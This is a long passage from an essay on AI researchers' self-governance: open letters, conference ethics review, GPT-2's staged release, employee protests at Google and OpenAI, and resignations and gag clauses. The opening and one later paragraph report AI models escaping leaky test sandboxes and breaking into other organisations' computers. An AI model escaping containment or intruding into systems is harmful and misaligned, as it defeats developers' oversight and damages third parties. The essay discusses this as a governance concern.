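LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computing with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. The signatories partly agreed with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But they also wanted models that behave more predictably. Boursorama's *IA*, an AFP report, says they expected much more damage to critical infrastructure if practices didn't change.

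Both could be right about the cause. A sandbox that contained a weaker model may fail to contain a better one, so poor engineering doesn't show that the models are harmless.

LeCun's wider disagreement explains why he would reject most of the other statements too. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, covers an interview in which LeCun also called Amodei "deluded". *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* summarises his reasons. He thinks that today's language models don't understand the real world and won't lead to superintelligence, and that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence alone. In his view, company leaders spread alarm so that governments will restrict open-source AI, which competes with their products. He would regulate particular uses of AI and leave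 research alone.

The charge of self-interest is reasonable, since strict rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. It also applies to LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs. Even if his prediction about language models is right, it wouldn't make the present ones safe, because the models that broke into other organisations' computers did so without being superintelligent.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who study the harms of language models, immediately rejected the 2023 pause letter because they thought it took companies' claims too seriously. Blue and Hogan recount their objection that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" oversold the technology, made the software seem responsible for its effects, and distracted people from the companies that built and profited from it.

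Critics can also gather signatures. Taylor (2023) reported that more than 1,370 people, including business founders and academics, had signed a letter rejecting the idea that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity. In July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the statement on pacing competed with another open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Signatures show that a view has support, but the totals don't measure opinion across the field, because people who disagree can sign a rival letter or none at all.

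### Who entitled them to choose?

Even a letter that every AI researcher signed would leave out most of the people whom AI affects. Blue and Hogan make this objection, using the Asilomar AI Principles as their main example. The Future of Life Institute decided whom to invite in 2017, and its guests decided which risks mattered and how to describe them. The public could read or endorse the result but had no part in shaping the agenda. Nobody had to obey the principles, but Blue and Hogan argue that they were still a form of power, because when experts define a problem first, lawmakers and the public end up responding to the experts' version of it.

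Blue and Hogan make the same complaint about the biologists' 1975 meeting, but think the AI meeting was worse. The biologists were mostly publicly funded and discussed hazards present in their own laboratories. The 2017 meeting brought together wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI, who discussed largely unknown dangers of future systems. Leading critics of the harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance, were absent. Blue and Hogan think the institute used the principles to promote *longtermism*, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority.

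Some of the biologists themselves had doubts about repeating the exercise. Many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, where participants concluded that the earlier approach no longer suited technologies with strong commercial interests and a divided public. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 halt, wrote in 2008 that it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field, which is already the case in frontier AI.

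Supporters of the letters can reply that if researchers say nothing, a few companies still decide how fast to build AI, and no electorate chose that pace either. The 2023 letter said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Researchers also know about dangers that outsiders can't easily see, and the public can't decide democratically about a risk it hasn't been told about. Some dangers that sounded speculative in 2017, such as systems escaping their developers' control, have since become real.

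This reply justifies speaking out better than it justifies making the decision. A letter to a government leaves the final choice with people whom voters can remove, at least in a democracy, while an agreement among companies does not. The objection is therefore weaker against the statements of July and October 2026 than against the first request in the 2023 letter, which was that the laboratories pause and write the rules with experts of their choosing. It still applies to all of them, because the people who write the letters choose which dangers governments hear about.

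Some organisers have tried to meet the objection by involving more people. The Statement on Superintelligence made public support a condition for going ahead, and Bengio wrote beside his signature that the public needed "a much stronger say" in such decisions. Fortune (2025) reported a poll in which the public generally agreed with the statement, although the institute that wrote the statement also ran the poll. Trade unions, religious groups and consumer campaigners have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), giving it a much broader base than a letter from scientists. Blue and Hogan warn that consultation can become a substitute for political decisions. They want the public to have a say in what AI is for, and regulators to have the power to halt harmful uses.

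## Conference rules and limits on publication

Ignoring an open letter carries no penalty, but academics can penalise researchers by refusing to publish their papers. Rejection matters a good deal in AI because researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, and a doctoral student with several papers at NeurIPS or ICML finds a job more easily than one with none. Most reviewers and organisers are researchers themselves, so they could agree to reject certain kinds of work.

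So far, AI conferences have used their power to reject papers mainly against research that mistreats people or their data. None of the largest conferences rejects papers because they would make AI more capable too quickly.

### A paper's path through NeurIPS

Suppose a team trains a model to recognise people by the way they walk, using videos it collected from the internet, and submits a paper about it to NeurIPS. The NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers (2026) sets out how the conference handles such a paper.

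Researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS must follow its code of ethics, which dates from April 2023 according to the *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Researchers who build a dataset about real people should ask for their consent or explain why they couldn't. They have to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, and they shouldn't use datasets that their creators have withdrawn. They should also consider how others could misuse their work, for example to spy on people or impersonate them.

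NeurIPS forbids very little outright. It doesn't accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits work that facilitates illegal activity. A general training method that also improved weapons would be acceptable, because improving weapons isn't its primary goal.

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS complete a checklist on matters such as research ethics and effects on society. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward frankness about possible harm, and they shouldn't normally reject a paper because its authors answered "no" to some of the questions. Authors can therefore be honest without much fear of rejection, but they can also admit that their work carries a risk and go ahead with it anyway.

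At NeurIPS, any reviewer can flag a paper for a possible breach of the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then read it, comment and suggest remedies, and the researchers can reply. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS describes this as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". Only the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and NeurIPS expects this to happen only in rare cases of gross violation. Ordinary reviewers can also mark a paper down for ethical problems, since the review form gives "unaddressed ethical considerations" as one reason for the lowest score.

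If a breach is discovered after publication, NeurIPS can revoke the paper's published status, inform the authors' employers and give the authors' names to other conferences.

### How often conferences use the penalty

The table's figures for the main track of NeurIPS 2021 come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). Its figures for language-processing conferences come from the Association for Computational Linguistics' (ACL's) *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. The other conferences in the table are ACL's sister events.

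| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 | 1 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 0 |

In all, the organisers rejected 25 of 1,864 flagged papers, or about 1.3 per cent. At EMNLP 2020, unusually, the ethics chairs started work only after the ordinary reviewing, which may explain why they saw so few papers and rejected so many of them.

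Counting only rejections understates the effect of ethics review, because organisers can also accept a paper on condition that its authors make changes. NeurIPS did this with eight papers in 2021 and eventually published them all. Some flagged papers are rejected for technical reasons first, as two were at ACL in 2021. Many flags are mistakes. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, reported that 103 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical problem. Among papers on datasets and benchmarks, they confirmed problems in 31 and thought four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

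Most flags concern how researchers did the work or whom it might treat unfairly. NeurIPS flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions in 2023, and discrimination, bias and fairness was the most common concern in the main track (NeurIPS, 2023). At FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, reviewers flagged 45 papers in 2025, most often because the authors hadn't mentioned approval by an ethics committee (FAccT, 2025). Reviewers can look for these problems in the text, but it is much harder to judge whether a new method will prove dangerous in three years.

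Reviewers disagree even on the easier matters. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 of them for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical problem. The team with the walking model might therefore face questions at one conference but not at another.

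A flag could still do some good if it persuaded the authors to change their research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, 2026) tested this at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. The number of flagged papers there rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues compared the submitted versions of 446 flagged papers, all rejected or withdrawn, with the new versions their authors later made public.

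In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of possible harm. Only 76 papers, or 17 per cent, had different methods or procedures, such as removing information that identified people or adding safety tests. The researchers also read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

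The sample leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may underestimate the effect. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, because new reviewers may otherwise not learn of the problem.

Some organisers would like to reject papers on ethical grounds more often. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a set of interviews about ethics at computer security conferences, found general support for rejecting even very important results if the researchers had obtained them unethically. One former chair said that if nobody is ever turned down, people who might want to act unethically have no incentive not to.

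Conferences can enforce their rules strictly. In 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of its submissions, because 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers had broken its rules on using language models in reviews (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). The organisers also say that they keep the names of people who break the reviewing rules and may give them to other conferences (ICML, *Peer-review Ethics*). ICML could act on this scale because it had a definite rule and could tell who had broken it, but no conference has a definite rule about which research is too dangerous to publish.

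### Who can be expelled under the ACM code

Professional societies can also punish people directly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has about 100,000 members. Its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (2018) covers anyone who works in computing, and includes duties to avoid harm and to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. Under the Code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. This seems to apply to frontier models, because developers can't predict their abilities.

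The ACM can expel researchers for breaking its code only if they are members. An expelled researcher can keep working in AI, whereas a doctor who loses a licence has to stop practising medicine. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR aren't ACM conferences. FAccT is, and its procedure for flagged papers refers to ACM guidance on the code (FAccT, 2026). The ACM hasn't announced expelling any AI researcher for building a system that was too dangerous.

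### What authors wrote when NeurIPS asked about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a *broader impact statement* on the ethical aspects of the work and its possible effects on society. Reviewers couldn't reject a paper because of the statement alone. The organisers hoped that writing it would make authors think harder about consequences.

Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers, almost 1,900 of them, for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022). They recorded each paper's subject and its authors' type of institution, then compared the statements' length, content and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. Some authors wrote only that the requirement didn't apply to them. The others varied widely in how seriously they took it, and were generally more willing to discuss benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that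 authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and sorted the passages by theme. Authors mentioned bias, privacy, the environment and jobs, and some suggested ways to reduce the harm. Some specified who might suffer and how, but others wrote about the effects of AI in general terms that told readers little about the paper itself.

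Neither study could show whether writing a statement had changed anyone's research. Authors write these statements after their experiments are finished, so few probably change course as a result.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement on broader impacts with the checklist. Authors should still consider possible harm, but they can discuss it anywhere in the paper. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. At Stanford, researchers applying for certain grants must discuss the risks with a panel before they receive the money, while they can still change the project's design.

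### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a different kind of restraint in February 2019, when it published a paper about its language model GPT-2 but released only a small version of the model. That version had 124 million numerical weights, or *parameters*, compared with 1.5 billion in the full one. OpenAI also withheld the training data and code. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse.

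The company called this an experiment. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, and gave outside researchers early access to larger versions so they could study the risks. It looked for signs of misuse between stages.

Others could follow the published description and train a similar model. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had built his own version of the full model and meant to release it, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that researchers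 needed such models to detect machine-written text.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, almost nine months after the first announcement. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had complained from the start that it was exaggerating the danger for publicity and preventing academics from checking its results.

The lack of misuse doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to wait. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest propagandists, or the delay may have discouraged them. Leahy's decision shows that persuasion can work on someone with no obligation to the company. But restraint could work only if every group able to copy the model held back, and Gokaslan and Cohen disagreed and released their copy. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, although the two graduates may well have been right that their release did no harm.

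OpenAI held on to the next model, GPT-3, for longer. From 2020 it let customers use the model through its own servers, so that it could watch for abuse and cut people off, and it could also charge them for access.

### When publishing helps attackers

OpenAI based its decision on the belief that publishing the full model would help people who wanted to misuse it more than it would help those trying to stop them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that which side publication helps more depends largely on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well they can use it, and whether defenders can turn it into a working protection.

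In a simplified example, ten criminal groups could use a new method of attack, and four of them would discover it without help. If the researchers keep it secret, those four attack systems that nobody has protected. If the researchers publish, all ten groups can attack, but defenders also learn of the method and protect a fraction *f* of the systems. The harm is proportional to 4 with secrecy and to 10(1 − *f*) with publication, so publishing does less harm only if defenders can protect more than 60 per cent of the systems.

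Software companies can often fix a weakness by sending a repair to most of their customers. Security researchers therefore have a long tradition of publishing the weaknesses they find, usually after giving the company time to fix them. NeurIPS expects the same of its authors. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that this tradition suits their field. If a model writes convincing falsehoods, the weakness is people's readiness to believe what they read, and nobody can send out a repair for that.

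The case for secrecy weakens quickly if attackers can find the method themselves. If nine of the ten groups would discover it anyway, publishing is better once defenders can protect more than 10 per cent of the systems. A researcher who overestimates how original an idea is will therefore keep too much secret. Researchers can also tell defenders privately, as OpenAI did with its research partners.

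This way of thinking is most useful for research that someone could turn into an attack. It helps less with a cheaper way to train any model, which has no obvious attackers or defenders and mainly speeds everybody up.

After GPT-2, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and campaigners, tried to make researchers' decisions about publication more systematic. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should say more in their papers about possible harmful consequences, and make it normal to discuss them. Heads of research groups should review consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who identify problems. Conferences and journals should consider consequences when judging papers, and set up a separate review for risk.

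Conferences have adopted much of the last part. They have done less about timing, and in 2026 Nishi and colleagues were still proposing that researchers submit their plans for ethical review before collecting data. None of the Partnership's recommendations carries a penalty, and most aim to make researchers think about harm rather than to stop particular work.

### Secrecy without restraint

When NeurIPS rejects a paper, it withholds its approval but doesn't keep the method private, because the team can still post the paper on a preprint server. Moderators there check that it is a genuine scientific paper on a suitable subject, but they don't send it to reviewers. Many teams post their papers before submitting them to NeurIPS, which allows this, so a paper may have been public for weeks when an ethics reviewer first reads it.

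Conferences are also struggling to keep up with submissions. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Applying a stricter ethical test to every paper would require many more expert reviewers.

Conference penalties affect frontier developers least, since they can choose not to submit papers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. The company cited competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and was delaying some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its market position.

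When an AI company keeps a method secret, it withholds the method from others without slowing its own work. Physicists who withheld their papers on fission in 1940 also went on working, but they wanted to keep the knowledge from a wartime enemy. AI companies mainly want to keep it from competitors. When a company also cites safety, outsiders can't tell how much safety affected the decision, because the company would keep the same things secret if it cared only about profit.

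Commercial secrecy may even make restraint harder, because it lets each company hope for the private lead that immediate publication ruled out in Gan's model. It has one safety advantage, since thousands of others can't copy a method that stays inside a few companies. A publication rule that served both aims would let the leading companies share findings with one another and keep the most dangerous ones from everyone else, but it would require the companies to trust one another, and they have little trust.

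### When governments divide the conferences

A conference can penalise only people who want to publish there, and disputes between the United States and China have twice threatened to drive Chinese researchers away. In May 2019 the US government restricted American firms' dealings with the Chinese company Huawei. The IEEE, a large engineering society based in New York, told its journal editors they could no longer use Huawei employees as reviewers. Those employees could still submit papers and attend conferences. Chinese scientists protested, and Zhang Haixia of Peking University resigned from two of the society's editorial boards. The IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules.

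A similar dispute broke out at NeurIPS in March 2026. The conference, whose parent foundation is in California, announced that it couldn't accept papers from organisations under US sanctions. According to the Reuters report *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (The Standard, 2026), the change effectively barred Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC.

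The response was much larger than in 2019. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, said it would stop funding trips to NeurIPS and stop counting NeurIPS papers in its funding programmes.

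NeurIPS apologised the same day. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy after* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the organisers as blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. According to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, the conference had linked to a US Treasury page covering more restrictions than it had to follow. NeurIPS replaced the link with one to the list of people and companies under sanctions, and said that, as in earlier years, it welcomed papers from everyone who complied with the law.

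Researchers used the boycott to punish the conference, and it worked within a week. But they were defending their own right to publish, so each had a personal reason to join. Someone who refuses to publish a dangerous result gives up something for the benefit of others. The Chinese organisations could also penalise researchers, because they fund and evaluate them.

Even a conference that corrects its mistake may lose authors. The Wire China (2026) quotes a scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee who wrote afterwards, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." It reports that authors based in China wrote 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles the ACM published last year, double the 2020 figure, while the share of papers co-written by Chinese and American researchers has been falling. If many Chinese researchers moved to conferences at home, the NeurIPS code of ethics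 would no longer apply to their work, and any future limit on publishing dangerous methods would need the agreement of organisers in both countries.

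## Researchers who refuse the work

A conference can't penalise a company that sends it no papers, but the company still needs researchers. If enough of them refuse a project, the company loses time, money and staff.

Suppose a company has twelve specialists who can build a certain system, and a contract for that system would bring in $3 million of profit. Recruiters can find one new specialist a month, and each empty post costs the company $100,000 a month in delays. If one specialist threatens to leave over the contract, the company would probably keep the contract, because it risks losing only $100,000. If eight threaten to leave together, one post would be empty for one month, another for two, and so on up to eight, for a total of 36 months. The delays would cost $3.6 million, which is more than the contract's profit. Losing seven specialists would cost only $2.8 million. If recruiters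 could find two people a month, eleven of the twelve would have to join the threat for the cost to exceed the profit.

Whether a refusal succeeds depends on how scarce the specialists' skills are and how many of them take part. They must also ask for something the company can do, since no threat can make it end a war or stop a rival. And they need some protection from dismissal, because otherwise the company can fire the first few who refuse before others join them.

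### Project Maven

In 2018 Google's staff had most of these advantages. That March, news broke that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the final number of signatures at roughly 4,000 and says that several people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

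Google also published AI principles that June. It promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. In October it withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

Google could easily grant the staff's request, since it only had to let one contract lapse. Google also made a pledge, but it was voluntary, and the company could withdraw it without asking anyone. It did so on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, in a post that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, helped to write.

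The Pentagon carried on with Maven after Google left. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says that the military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war. The protest changed what Google did for some years but may have done little to slow the programme. It also damaged Google's standing as a supplier. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on the company because it had backed out in 2018.

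### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers can also refuse to work with an institution that doesn't employ them. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They feared that the centre would develop autonomous weapons, and said they would not collaborate with any part of the university until its president assured them that the centre wouldn't. He immediately denied any such plan, and the organisers called off the boycott within about a week.

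KAIST gave way quickly because the demand required little change. It kept the centre and promised not to do something it said it had never planned to do. The boycotters could not inspect the centre afterwards, so they had to rely on the president's word. They could have resumed the boycott if he broke it, but only if someone told them he had.

### The letters of 2026

The next large dispute began in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon dropped the company and labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

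Employees of Anthropic's rivals tried to hold their own companies to the same limits. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent* puts the total number of signatories in March at nearly 1,000. The signatories wanted all the companies to refuse so that the Pentagon couldn't play them off against one another.

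After OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, staff dissented, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Sam Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Because customers protested too, it is hard to say how much the staff's own protest achieved.

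In April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, because Google couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models on secret networks. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports that two-fifths of them worked in the AI division and more than 18 held senior posts. About a third of the signatories withheld their names. Within days, Google signed a classified contract with the Pentagon. It says that Google's AI "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One DeepMind researcher said the letter eventually had about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the Maven total.

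Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, thought Google would barely notice if 100 ordinary engineers quit, because a few people who are very hard to replace drive the work on AI (Turner 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body, which Hassabis passed to his policy staff.

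Dean publicly supported Anthropic's court case, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to leave. Turner resigned after Google signed the deal. Dean left the company later in the summer, and nothing public shows that the deal was the reason. His case shows the weakness of relying on one star researcher, because the outcome then depends on whether that person is willing to leave.

### Why the staff had more power in 2018

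In 2020 Belfield attributed the successes of AI activism to a shared culture and a shortage of people with the right skills. Hassabis had made the second point in 2019, when he said that "researchers individually have a lot of power". Belfield also described the staff of technology companies as a *veto player*, a party whose agreement is needed for any change. He argued that companies and the government both wanted more military AI but couldn't have it while the researchers objected.

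By 2026 the researchers no longer had a veto. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, gives several reasons in an article. Layoffs and cost-cutting have made technology workers easier to intimidate, and executives hope AI will replace some engineers. After Maven, Google also closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which staff had used to organise. Some employees didn't know about the 2026 letter.

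Belfield had expected some of this, warning that a growing supply of trained people could weaken researchers' bargaining power and that a larger community might be less united. He didn't foresee that the government would punish a company for refusing. Google lost a contract by giving way to its staff in 2018. In 2026 it could point to Anthropic and argue that refusing might cost it far more, and that it was doing nothing unusual because its competitors had accepted similar terms.

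The best researchers are still in short supply. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because it is so worried about losing people. Researchers who are that hard to replace have some power if they can act together, which is why some of them want a union.

DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union voted in May to request recognition, with 98 per cent in favour. They wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds. They also discussed a "research strike", in which staff would stop work that significantly improved Gemini, Google's main AI model. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a conciliation service.

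The talks didn't satisfy the unions. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. By December the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 London staff.

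A recognised union would make it harder for Google to dismiss people one at a time. In 2024 the company fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). But Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. DeepMind's lawyers argue that staff may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. The individual right to refuse may be the demand most likely to succeed, because it is easier to present as a working condition than a ban on military customers is.

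### Leaving, and speaking afterwards

A researcher who resigns hurts the company once and then loses any influence inside it. But she can warn the public without asking the company's permission, if her contract allows it.

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement quoted by Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that he thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

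Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon admitted his departure would not slow the race. He hoped that other researchers would demand different conditions. According to Stanciuc's (2026) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him and said that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace later that month, but there is no public evidence that Coxon prompted this.

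Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over existing military contracts. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had left for similar reasons earlier in October.

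Both then drew attention to a *non-disparagement clause* in their contracts, which forbade them to criticise the company and had no end date. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch published the clause and that other British staff then found it in their own contracts. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. A few days later Google said that it had removed the lifelong part from new contracts. Existing contracts did not change, although by December DeepMind was considering amending them too. Liguori and Kirsch had little bargaining power left as individuals, but the change they won will help other employees who want to speak out.

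Money can also keep people quiet. AI companies give researchers much of their pay in shares that *vest*, or become the employee's own, over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the shares that haven't vested. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares had vested. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing even shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

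The law offers some protection to people who report dangers. In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a *protected disclosure*. A disclosure qualifies only if the employee reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of the failures listed in the Act, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. Going to a journalist is harder to justify under the Act than going to the employer or a regulator. Coxon's general claim that companies are gambling with people's lives might not qualify, because much of it is opinion about lawful conduct.

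In 2025 California passed a law that forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or a manager. It covers those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who works on pretraining might fall outside it. Neither law gives people a general right to refuse lawful work they think is wrong. Even an unenforceable clause can discourage employees, since few want to pay for a court case to find out whether it is enforceable. One DeepMind employee thought this was the purpose of Google's clause.

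### If I refuse, someone else will do it

Researchers who stay often say that if they left, somebody less careful would take the job. Companies make the same argument about their rivals. Coxon's statement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, describes this attitude at Anthropic. He wrote that people there understand the risks but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves.

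The argument works well for someone acting alone. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident with a careful engineer on it, and an 11 per cent chance with her replacement. If her refusal can't stop the project, it raises the risk by one percentage point.

Now suppose she and her colleagues refuse together, and the company gives up the project with probability *p*. The risk is then (1 − *p*) × 11 per cent, which is below 10 per cent when *p* is more than one-eleventh, or about 9 per cent. So a modest chance of success can justify refusing. If an equally careless rival would take up the abandoned project half the time, the group needs about an 18 per cent chance of success.

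Two cases support the pessimists. The Pentagon found other contractors for Maven, and in 2026 it responded to Anthropic by turning to companies that accepted its terms. A refusal that covers only one company moves the work elsewhere, perhaps after a delay. But the replacement argument is partly self-fulfilling, because if careful researchers at every company stay on the grounds that the others would carry on without them, they all carry on.

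Turner asks what careful people have done with the influence that staying is supposed to give them. Hassabis and other signatories of the 2018 weapons pledge were at Google when it agreed to the Pentagon deal, yet the contract contained no binding limits on weapons or surveillance. Turner grants that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, though outsiders can't check this. He also thinks that people who stay after the company crosses a limit they had stated make their next threat to leave less believable. But if everyone with scruples left, the remaining staff would have less reason to object to anything. A researcher with real influence over safety has a better case for staying than one who improves the model's general ability and hopes to be consulted.

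Some people refuse for reasons that the replacement argument doesn't address. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had become too ashamed to work for Google, which would have been a reason to leave even if she had known that someone would replace her the next morning.

### When software can do the work

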